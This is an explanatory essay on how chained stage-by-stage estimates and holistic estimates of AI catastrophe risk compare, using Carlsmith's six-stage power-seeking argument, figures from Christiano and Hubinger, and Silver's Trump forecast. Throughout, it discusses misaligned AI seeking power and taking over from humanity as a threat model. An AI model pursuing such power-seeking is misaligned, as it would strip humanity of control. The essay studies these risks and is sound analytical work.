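# What a gap between a chained product and a holistic AI risk estimate can show about bias

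## The two kinds of estimate and how they are compared

People who estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe use two main methods. Some break the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Others estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly. The two methods can give different answers, even when the same person uses both. Whether the difference is a sign of bias, meaning a tendency to err in one direction and not just at random, depends first on what each number estimates.

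Each step in such a series is a stage, and multiplying the stage probabilities gives the chained product. A holistic estimate is a probability that someone assigns to the outcome as a whole, without multiplying. The gap is how far the holistic estimate is above or below the chained product.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a chained estimate in unusual detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He also revised the estimate publicly and explained why, which makes it a good case to study.

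### Subjective probabilities and the chain rule

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so the risk can't be estimated by counting past cases. The estimates are subjective probabilities, numbers between 0% and 100% that express how confident a particular person is. Someone who puts 20% on rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. A person's probabilities should obey the rules of probability, and are called coherent if they do, but coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Two people can also give different probabilities for the same event and both be coherent.

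A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A happens. The chain rule uses it to give the probability of both:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

In an example from Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of AI doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The chance of a scary-smart GPT-6 followed by doom is then 80% × 50% = 40%, because doom follows in half of the 80% of cases where the model is scary smart.

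The second number has to be the probability of doom within the 80 futures. This person's overall probability of doom, across both kinds of future, is 42%. Multiplying 80% by 42% gives about 34%, which is too low because the 42% already includes the futures where GPT-6 disappoints.

With more stages the rule just keeps going. For six:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

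### Carlsmith's six stages

Carlsmith worries about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose objectives are not what its makers wanted. He is particularly concerned with AI that seeks power over people because power would help it reach those objectives. His argument has six premises and covers the period up to 2070.

| Stage (by 2070) | Probability, given all earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|
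| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands what gaining power over people would bring about | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
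| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The last entry is Carlsmith's "~5%". The 40% in the middle column is his probability that humanity would lose power to AI if misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall probability of that outcome. His reasons show him trying to imagine such a world. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing power, but a civilisation that has let things get that far is already doing badly.

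Each stage of a chained estimate still requires a holistic judgment, but about a narrower question, and multiplication then combines the answers. Carlsmith's 65% for stage 1, for example, came mostly from his own forecast of AI progress, and he admitted that he had not thought very much about his 95% for stage 6.

He acknowledged that the results were unstable. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also tried a version with three premises: the systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). That product is 4.55%, which he again reported as about 5%. The second premise is given 35% rather than 40% because the shorter version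 no longer assumes strong incentives to build such systems.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without new figures for the stages. He explained the change in a 2023 essay. His earlier 5% included a 65% chance that the advanced systems would exist, so it implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. When he imagined facing machines that outstrip people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more than 8% scared. By his account, he raised his estimate because the last five stages multiplied together came out lower than his direct judgment of the same risk. If he kept the 65%, a total above 10% puts that conditional risk above 15%. He left open whether new evidence also justified the change or he had just been wrong before.

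His latest published figure is vaguer. Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. This figure should not be treated as an update of the 5%, because he gave no stages or deadline and did not limit the claim to AI that seeks power.

### Estimates without a chain

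Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, lectured in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened with the claim he considered most important, that the next three years carry "a high risk of an AI takeover". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

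In those statements, Christiano did not give or multiply separate probabilities for stages such as the systems being misaligned or people failing to correct them. A listener who disagrees with his estimate therefore can't identify which stage's probability to dispute, but the estimate also doesn't depend on his having listed the right stages.

A holistic estimate can still have plenty of reasoning behind it, some of which may involve a stage. A few days later Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He added that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within the year if development did not slow (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Dividing 10% by one third does not give his chance of takeover given superintelligence, because the 10% allows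 for the possibility that developers slow down and the one third assumes that they don't. Using his full-speed figure instead would give something above 30%, but only if a takeover within the year requires superintelligence.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate with even less supporting detail, a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed such an extinction and that no field has a track record of predicting one. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the 40% at Carlsmith's fifth stage.

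### The chain event and the catastrophe event

Carlsmith's 5% is for nearly everyone losing power by 2070, Christiano's even odds are for AI systems being in charge within three years, and Hubinger's 10% is for everyone being dead within ten. These are different events, so we can't learn anything about anyone's bias by subtracting one estimate from another. Even when the date and the kind of disaster are the same, a chained product and a holistic estimate are usually probabilities of different events.

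The chain event is the event that every stage in the chain comes true. The catastrophe event is the event that the catastrophe happens by any route, whether or not the chain describes it. For a chain that ends in the catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does at stage 6, this identity links them:

P(catastrophe) = P(chain event) + P(catastrophe without the full chain)

The overall probability of catastrophe is the probability of the full chain plus the probability of catastrophe without it, because every catastrophic future either contains the full chain or doesn't. In the GPT-6 example, the chain has a probability of 40%. There is also a 20% chance that GPT-6 isn't scary-smart and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case, which adds 2%. The total is 42%, so someone can consistently report 40% for the chain and 42% overall.

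Carlsmith did a rough version of this sum himself. He wrote that he would raise his 5% by "a percentage point or two" to account for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might build the dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to. That gives 6% or 7%, though he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

The second term grows when catastrophe is defined more broadly. Carlsmith's adjustment leaves out disasters in which AI empowers the wrong people, or in which misaligned AI does damage without seeking power. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at about 12%, of which 6 percentage points come from disasters other than losing control of the AI. The paper divides the total by kind of disaster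 rather than into a full chain and the rest, but the sum works the same way. Its 6% for loss of control and its 12% total are consistent even though they differ by a factor of two.

The two events are easy to confuse. In the introduction to his report, Carlsmith gave the revised figure of more than 10% as the probability of the chain event, in which all six premises are true. In the chapter on probabilities, he gave it as the probability of the catastrophe event, existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, without mentioning the premises.

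The wording of the stages also matters. Any future that satisfies the six premises of Carlsmith's long chain also satisfies the three of his short chain, so the short chain can't be less probable. Yet his figures give 4.55% for the short chain and 5.14% for the long one. This difference means little, since he rounded both to 5% and said that small differences were in the noise, but it suggests that a gap has to be larger than this to be worth explaining.

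### Measuring the gap

For example, the chained product for a catastrophe might be 5% and the holistic estimate for the same catastrophe 10%. These figures are close to the ones Carlsmith gave in 2021 and 2022, although his 2022 figure was "more than 10%" and he did not say whether he estimated it in stages.

The simplest way to compare a chained product of 5% with a holistic estimate of 10% is to take the difference, which is 5 percentage points. A second measure is the ratio, which is 2. A third is the difference in log odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 5% is odds of 1/19, and 10% is odds of 1/9. The natural logarithms of these odds are −2.94 and −2.20, so the gap is about 0.75.

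Small probabilities show why the choice matters. All three pairs below are 5 points apart.

| Chained product | Holistic estimate | Ratio | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 | 3.98 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 0.20 |

The difference in percentage points doesn't show how much more the two figures disagree in the first row than in the last. In the first row, the catastrophe is extremely unlikely according to one figure and a serious danger according to the other, while in the last row the two figures nearly agree.

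Ratios also suit a chained estimate because doubling any one stage doubles the product, so a ratio shows how much the stages would have to change to close the gap. Each stage may not have to change much. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by 15% of its own value, so that 65% becomes about 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46%, increases the product from 5.1% to 10.3%.

The ratio between two estimates depends on whether they are stated as chances of catastrophe or of escaping it, but the size of their gap in log odds does not. Stated as a 95% and a 90% chance of escape, the same two opinions have a ratio of 0.95, which looks like agreement, while their gap in log odds is still 0.75, with the sign reversed. Ratios are also limited for high estimates, since no probability above 50% can double. Below about 10%, the choice between ratios and log odds makes little practical difference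 because odds and probabilities are nearly equal. The plain difference is still useful because the identity above is a sum, so subtracting gives the probability of catastrophe without the full chain in percentage points.

None of these measures shows which of the two figures is wrong, if either is. People arguing about this often cite two errors. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. The multiple-stage fallacy, named by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

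## What the direction of a gap can and cannot establish

Suppose someone multiplies their stage probabilities and gets 5%, but estimates 10% when they consider the risk as a whole. A reader who knows about the multiple-stage fallacy will probably conclude that multiplying made the 5% too low, while one who knows about the conjunction fallacy may conclude that a detailed story about AI taking over made the 10% too high. Both readers have the same two numbers, so their disagreement must come from something they have added.

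Written out in full, the argument for blaming the multiplication goes like this:

1. The 5% and the 10% are estimates of the same event.
2. The same person made both, at the same time and from the same evidence.
3. One person can't coherently give one event two probabilities, so at least one of the figures is wrong.
4. The 5% is below the true probability.
5. It is too low because of something about multiplying stages that would make other products too low as well, and not because of a chance slip.

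Therefore, multiplying stages makes estimates of AI risk too low.

If the first two steps hold, the third follows from the rules of probability. Those rules don't support the fourth or fifth step. Someone who replaces the fourth step with "the 10% is above the true probability" can argue just as validly that holistic judgment makes estimates too high.

The first two steps can also fail. Carlsmith published his two figures a year apart, so his views could have been coherent both times and changed in between.

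### When both figures are for the chain event

A person can estimate the chain event holistically, for example by reading Carlsmith's six premises and judging how likely they are all to be true, without multiplying anything. The chained product estimates the same event, so the two figures should be equal to be coherent. If the holistic estimate is higher, either the product is too low or the holistic estimate is too high. If it is lower, either the product is too high or the holistic estimate is too low. Both figures can be wrong in either case.

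In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) illustrated this kind of mismatch with someone who estimates a 40% chance of developing cancer, a 70% chance of dying of it if they do, and a 35% chance of dying of cancer. The first two figures multiply to 28%, which should match the 35% because nobody can die of cancer without developing it. The person could fix the mismatch by lowering the 35% to 28%, raising the 40% to 50%, raising the 70% to 87.5%, or adjusting all three figures a little. The three figures alone don't show which of these changes is right.

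The same paper includes real judgments in which the gap goes the other way. One author estimated how another would eventually die. He put 12% on an unnatural death, which leaves 88% for a natural one, and 41% on heart failure if the death was natural. Multiplying 88% by 41% gives 36%, but his direct estimate for heart failure was 33%. For cancer, both the product and his direct estimate were 27%. Because multiplying made no difference for cancer, the heart failure figures alone are not enough to conclude that multiplying makes estimates too high.

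The error may lie outside the two figures being compared. The author's direct estimates for the three kinds of natural death added up to 83%, but he used 88% for natural death in his product. With 83%, his product for heart failure would have been 34%, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

### When the holistic estimate is for the catastrophe event

People who give a single number for AI risk usually mean catastrophe by any route, so their estimate can coherently be higher than the chained product, as in the GPT-6 example. Someone who says 5% for the chain and 10% for catastrophe is committed to a chance of about 5.3% that catastrophe happens anyway in the 95% of cases where the chain fails. They may be wrong about that, but the gap gives no reason to think so.

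A holistic estimate below the product is never coherent. Suppose someone accepts all six of Carlsmith's probabilities but puts 3% on the catastrophe. By those six probabilities, about 51 of 1,000 equally likely futures contain the full chain. The chain ends in catastrophe, so all 51 are catastrophic, but a 3% estimate allows only 30 catastrophic futures.

A holistic estimate below the product is inconsistent with it only if the chain ends in the catastrophe and both figures have the same deadline. The first five of Carlsmith's stages end with humanity losing power, and he thought there was a 5% chance that this would not be an existential catastrophe. The product of those five stages is 5.4%, so a person can coherently give 5.4% for that loss of power and 5.2% for catastrophe. A holistic estimate for 2050 can also coherently be lower than a product for 2070.

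| Holistic estimate is for | Above the chained product | Below the chained product |
|---|---|---|
| The chain event | Incoherent. The product is too low, the holistic estimate is too high, or both figures are wrong. | Incoherent. The product is too high, the holistic estimate is too low, or both figures are wrong. |
| The catastrophe event | Possibly coherent. The difference is the probability of catastrophe without the full chain. | Incoherent. The product is too high, the holistic estimate is too low, or both figures are wrong. |

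A chained product that is lower than the person's holistic estimate can be coherent with it. This case matters most for AI risk, because the usual complaint about chained estimates is that they are lower than people's overall judgment. To show that the two estimates are incoherent, a critic has to show that the holistic estimate was for the same event as the chain, or that the person's probability for other routes is too small to fill the gap. This is hard to show even when the estimates come from a careful writer like Carlsmith, who described his revised figure both as the probability of the chain event and as the overall risk.

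### Why incoherence doesn't identify the wrong number

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book helped found the modern theory of subjective probability, saw this as a shortcoming of his own theory. He wrote that an inconsistency can usually be removed in several ways, and that "the theory gives no guidance for choosing" among them. He observed that people tend to keep the opinion they feel sure of and give up the other, but he could not say precisely what feeling sure means.

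Lindley and colleagues compared a person stating probabilities to a surveyor measuring land. If the measured angles of a triangular field add up to 182 degrees, at least one measurement is wrong, but the total doesn't show which. The surveyor can measure again, but a person who has given a probability remembers it and the reasoning behind it, so asking again doesn't produce an independent measurement.

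They also distinguished coherence from two other standards. One is agreement with a known answer, which exists for the probability of a royal flush in poker but not for most questions people care about. The other is calibration. A forecaster who gives a two-thirds chance of rain on many days is calibrated if it rains on two thirds of those days. A gap shows only that the estimates are incoherent. Deciding which one is wrong requires a known answer or a track record, and neither exists for AI catastrophe.

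Without a record, people fall back on general suspicion of one method. Carlsmith was wary of this. He accepted that multiplying many conditional probabilities may introduce biases, but pointed out that this doesn't make another method better. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a direct forecast can hide that. Equally, evidence that people overrate detailed stories, including the laboratory evidence on conjunctions, doesn't make anybody's stage probabilities right.

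### What the gap measures

A little algebra shows how much information a gap contains. The algebra uses a true probability, which is an awkward idea for an event that will either happen or not, so here it means the probability that the available evidence supports. Bias is the part of an estimate's error that would tend to recur if similar people used the same method on similar questions, and random error is the part that would average out to zero.

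In log odds, the two estimates are then:

chained product = T + B₁ + E₁

holistic estimate = T + D + B₂ + E₂

T is the true log odds of the chain event. B₁ and B₂ are the biases of the two estimates, and E₁ and E₂ are their random errors. D is the true log odds of the event in the holistic estimate minus T. D is zero if both estimates are for the chain event, and zero or more if the holistic estimate is for the catastrophe event.

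Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

gap = (B₂ − B₁) + D + (E₂ − E₁)

The truth, T, and any bias that the two estimates share have cancelled out. This leaves the difference between their biases, mixed with the random errors and any difference between the events they estimate.

The original estimates of 5% and 10% differ by 0.75 in log odds. Even if both are estimates of the chain event and neither contains random error, they are consistent with very different true values.

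| True probability | Bias of the 5% product | Bias of the 10% holistic estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.53 | +1.28 | 0.75 |
| 10% | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20% | −1.56 | −0.81 | 0.75 |

If the truth is 10%, the critics of multiplication are right about this case, because the 5% product is too low and the 10% holistic estimate is accurate. If the truth is 3%, both figures are too high, and replacing 5% with 10% makes the error larger. If the truth is 20%, the product is too low, but the holistic estimate is still only half the true value. If the truth is around 7%, the product is too low and the holistic estimate is too high, so the critics of both methods are right.

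With these assumptions, the gap shows that the holistic estimate is biased upwards by 0.75 relative to the product. Someone who already knew the bias of one method could use this to work out the bias of the other. Without that knowledge, the gap doesn't show whether either method overstates the risk.

A gap of zero is no more conclusive. It means either that the two biases are equal, in which case both could still be large, or that the other terms happen to offset the difference between them. Carlsmith, for example, noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk, many of them his friends and colleagues, were "heavily selected for being concerned" about it, and he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't easily correct. That distortion could raise both his probability for each stage and his holistic estimate. To the extent that it raised the product and the holistic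 estimate by the same amount in log odds, comparing them would not reveal it.

Agreement between estimates is even weaker evidence when someone has worked to produce it. In an appendix, Carlsmith reworded his argument in terms of humanity being fine and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches his 5% chance of it happening. But he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he admitted that he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He didn't think the exercise did much to rule out bias.

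An extreme example from Lindley and colleagues shows that coherent forecasts can be far from accurate. A weather forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain when the next day turns out wet and a 40% chance when it turns out dry. Each forecast is coherent, since the forecaster can give "no rain" the remaining probability. But anyone who knows the forecaster's record should be certain of rain on hearing "60%". This correction comes entirely from the record, and checking the forecaster's probabilities against each other would not reveal it.

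### How much of a gap can be random

The last term in the equation, the difference in random errors, can be large for a chained product because each stage adds its own error.

Suppose each of six stage probabilities is off by a typical factor of 1.3, meaning that about two times in three, the stated figure is between the right figure divided by 1.3 and the right figure times 1.3. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262. If the six errors are independent, their squares add up on average, so the typical error in the logarithm of the product is the square root of 6 × 0.262², or about 0.64. The product is therefore typically off by a factor of about 1.9. This is less than 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, because some stages will be too high while others are too low.

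If the true value is 5%, an error of this size puts roughly two products in three between about 2.6% and 9.5%. The holistic estimate contains random error too. If it is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors in the logarithms of both figures follow a bell curve, the two figures will differ by a factor of two or more about 36% of the time even if neither is biased. A single pair like 5% and 10% is therefore poor evidence of bias, even when both figures are clearly for the same event.

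The calculation is rough for high probabilities, because 1.3 times 80% or 95% is more than 100%. If Carlsmith's 80% and 95% estimates were exactly right and only the other four stages varied, the typical factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.7.

It would rise if the errors were correlated. Someone in a gloomy mood may give a higher probability at every stage, so the errors no longer cancel. If all six stages are too high by a factor of 1.3, the product is too high by the full factor of 4.8.

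Carlsmith's central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood, which suggests that this happens. A tenfold range only requires the probability at each of the six stages to be about 1.5 times as high on his most worried days as on his least worried ones. He tried low-end and high-end figures for the stages, and also had a computer model draw the stage probabilities at random from ranges. The random draws gave a slightly narrower spread than the 1% to 40% he had found before, but he warned that the model missed some of the correlations between stages. Independent draws will seldom be high at all six stages at once, but a bad mood could easily raise all six together.

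These swings are large compared with the gap. A product of 5% on one day and a holistic estimate of 10% on another would both be within the range Carlsmith attributed to mood. His revised figure of more than 10% is just outside it, so if he judged the range correctly, mood does not fully explain the revision. Averaging estimates from many days would reduce the effect of mood, but a person who remembers their earlier answers may repeat them.

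### Whether splitting a question reduces random error

Decision analysts often recommend breaking a question into parts because the parts are easier to judge. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) compared the random error of a decomposed estimate with that of a direct one to work out when decomposition makes an estimate more consistent. They derived an expression showing that the effect of decomposition on random error depends on the characteristics of the component judgments.

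By the calculation above, a product of six independent stages with equal typical errors has an error, in logarithms, about 2.4 times that of a single stage. The product is therefore steadier than a holistic estimate only if the holistic estimate's logarithmic error is typically more than 2.4 times that of a single stage. If each stage is typically off by a factor of 1.3, the holistic estimate would have to be typically off by a factor of more than 1.9. This is quite possible for a question as unfamiliar as AI catastrophe, but several of the stages are unfamiliar too.

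Other ways of splitting a question are less sensitive to an error in one estimate. In an example from Lindley and colleagues, a person estimates the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade. The person puts it at 50% if somebody develops effective new solar technology and 80% if nobody does, and thinks the technology is as likely as not. The overall estimate is the average, 65%. An error of 10 percentage points in one of the conditional figures moves that average by only 5 points. A chain multiplies its estimates instead of averaging them, so overstating any stage by 10% of its value overstates the product by 10%.

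Most of the encouraging experiments involve averages or sums. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, had graduate business students give probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, directly and by way of a related event, much as in the solar example. When the students repeated the questionnaire, the estimates built from conditional probabilities changed less than the direct ones. They were also more accurate when scored against the correct answers. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, had people rate six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, and combined each job's ratings in a weighted sum. Scores changed less between sessions when people rated more separate attributes, up to twelve, although each further split helped less. Neither experiment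 tested a product of six probabilities for an unlikely event, so they are only weak evidence that a chained estimate of AI risk is steadier than a holistic one.

### When random mistakes push in one direction

Random mistakes don't always average out, particularly for small probabilities. Suppose a person judges how likely an event is by imagining many possible futures and counting the ones where it happens, but misclassifies one future in twenty at random. If the event happens in 5 out of 100 futures, they will on average miss 0.25 of those 5 and wrongly count 4.75 of the other 95. Their estimate will average 9.5%, nearly double the true figure, because there are many more futures without the event to misclassify than futures with it. In the equation for the gap, this average error is part of B₂, the bias of the holistic estimate.

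The same mistakes change a probability near the middle of the scale much less. They turn 40% into 41%, 65% into 63.5%, 80% into 77% and 95% into 90.5%. If Carlsmith's six probabilities were exactly right, the true probability of the chain event would be 5.1%. A person who made these mistakes would get a chained product of 4.7% and a holistic estimate of 9.6%. The holistic estimate would be about twice the product, as expected under the multiple-stage fallacy, but the product would be nearly right.

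## Stage probabilities that are too low: dependence, incomplete conditioning and caution

Critics of chained estimates usually think the holistic estimate is roughly right and the product is too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) is the best-known account of how this happens. He thought multiplying stage probabilities could make almost anything look improbable, and he advised people not to reason this way at all. He had earlier called the fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people can commit it while warning each other about the conjunction fallacy.

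He thought people often multiply the overall probabilities of the stages when they should multiply conditional ones. When they try to condition, they don't change their minds as much as they would if the earlier stages really happened. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra stage lowers the product further. He also mentioned routes to the outcome that skip a stage, but those don't affect the probability that every stage happens, which is what the product estimates.

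### Ignoring the dependence between stages

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance of heads on the first flip is 50%, and so is the chance of ten heads in a row, because the first head shows that the coin has two heads. Someone who multiplies 50% by itself ten times gets about 0.1%. Although 50% is the right probability for each flip taken alone, the probability of heads on a flip that follows a head is 100%.

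AI risk could have a milder version of this structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires five stages, and the world is equally likely to be fragile or sturdy. In a fragile world, where AI is hard to control and institutions respond badly, each stage has a 90% chance of happening. In a sturdy world, each has a 30% chance. Within either kind of world, the stages are independent. Nobody knows which kind of world this is, so each stage taken alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying the five gives 7.8%. But all five stages happen in 59% of fragile worlds (0.9⁵) and 0.24% of sturdy ones (0.3⁵), so the true probability is the average of the two, 29.6%.

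| Stage | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Correct running product | Running product using 60% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |

Each stage that happens is evidence that the world is fragile, which makes the next stage more likely. After four stages have happened, the world is almost certainly fragile, and the probability of the fifth is close to 90%. A person who considered both kinds of world and judged well would put the probability of the whole outcome at about 30%. The product is 7.8%, which is lower by 1.6 in log odds, and the whole gap comes from error in the product.

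The conditional probabilities in the third column multiply to exactly 29.6%, so dependence between stages causes no error if each probability is conditioned correctly. Carlsmith's stages are surely correlated, but that alone doesn't make his estimate wrong, because he gave each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had happened. A critic has to argue that he didn't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect that assumption.

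The error from ignoring dependence also varies a great deal. If each stage were 65% likely in one kind of world and 55% likely in the other, the average would still be 60%, but the true figure for the whole chain would be 8.3%, barely above the 7.8% from multiplying the averages. With the original 90% and 30% but only two stages, ignoring dependence would give 36% instead of 45%.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post in which Carlsmith released his draft, said the error is likely to be large when people are competently working towards an outcome, because their effort and skill affect every step. The commenter thought it better in such cases to estimate that common cause directly. They were less sure that AI catastrophe is like this, since people have an obvious incentive to avoid it, but allowed that a single cause might explain several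 of the steps.

Dependence between stages can also make the product too high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI causes a trillion-dollar disaster. Governments leave AI mostly unrestricted in 95% of the futures without such a disaster, but in only 55% of the futures with one, because the disaster frightens them. Overall, they leave it mostly unrestricted in 75% of futures. Someone who multiplies 50% by 75% gets a 37.5% chance of a disaster followed by no serious restrictions, but the right answer is 50% × 55% = 27.5%.

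Carlsmith took such responses seriously, noting that nuclear accidents had contributed to cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the US, and that a frightening enough AI failure might lead to bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He also noted that a response could fail because AI might advance too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, or because safer systems might cost so much that careful developers fall behind. A disaster would make people more willing to act, but it would also be evidence that they act badly, and it is hard to say in advance which matters more.

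If someone ignores dependence between the stages but has sound holistic judgment, their holistic estimate should be higher than the product when the stages share a cause, and lower when an early stage provokes resistance to the later ones. If the stages are independent, ignoring dependence causes no gap, however many stages there are.

### Silver's six stages

Carlsmith considered dependence, as most careful forecasters do. A subtler mistake is to assume that the earlier stages have happened but not think through what that would imply. Yudkowsky's main example of this comes from American politics.

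In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry based on Yudkowsky's argument, lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and multiplying 50% across all six gives 1.6%.

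By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky estimated that this meant roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom Silver expected to fade, trying to win delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already won early contests and outlasted rivals, and asked what the race would be like then.

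The case is weaker evidence than it looks. An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, and Arbital accepts that a low advance probability might have been reasonable. The contrast between 74% and 25% is stronger evidence, but the bettors in March knew how Trump had passed the four stages, as well as that he had passed them. In August, the right conditional probability was an average over all the ways he might pass them, including narrowly. Even if 25% was the right average, well-informed bettors could have given 74% in up to a third of the futures where he got that far, because a third of 74% is about 25%.

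Better figures for the last two stages wouldn't have corrected the forecast either. With 74% for the pair and 50% for each of the first four stages, Silver's August estimate would still have been only 4.6%, because most of his pessimism was about the early stages.

Silver changed his mind as the stages went by. Fortune (2016) reported that he gave Trump 12% or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted in Iowa or New Hampshire. At least four stages were still to come, so his original figure of 50% per stage would have given Trump at most 6%. This partly supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis, since watching Trump survive seems to have raised Silver's estimate more than imagining it had. But other evidence was arriving too. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* criticised FiveThirtyEight for committing to the six-stage theory, and argued that by January Trump had lasted long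 enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him. A forecaster who hadn't considered those rules in August would have had to revise his figures anyway.

In the five-stage example, incomplete conditioning can still make the product far too low. Suppose someone raises each probability only half as far above 60% as they should. Their probabilities are then 60%, 67.5%, 72%, 73.9% and 74.6%, which multiply to 16%. That is about twice what they would get by ignoring dependence, but little more than half the correct 29.6%.

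The error should be worst late in a chain and after surprising stages, because that is when a forecaster has the most to update on. A forecaster learns almost nothing when a stage that was 99% likely happens. Silver's fifth stage assumed four earlier successes that, on his figures, had a 6% chance of all happening. Carlsmith's fifth stage assumes four events to which he gave a joint probability of 13.5%. Anyone who imagines reaching either stage should be very surprised and ask what they had got wrong about the world.

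Carlsmith's later revision fits this account. When he pictured the advanced machines in front of him, he expected to be more worried than his probabilities for the last five stages implied, although those probabilities were already conditional on the machines existing. He may not have fully taken in that condition the first time, or the vivid picture may have frightened him more than the evidence justified. It isn't possible to tell which from his figures.

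### Whether stating the conditions is enough

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using a chain in which each stage is the failure of one way to avoid that outcome.

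| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones don't | Chance that none has worked so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

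He denied committing the fallacy, because he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. Silver's case seemed different to him because a candidate who passes the first three stages will very probably pass the rest, whereas misaligned AI and a lack of warnings still don't come close to guaranteeing that everyone dies.

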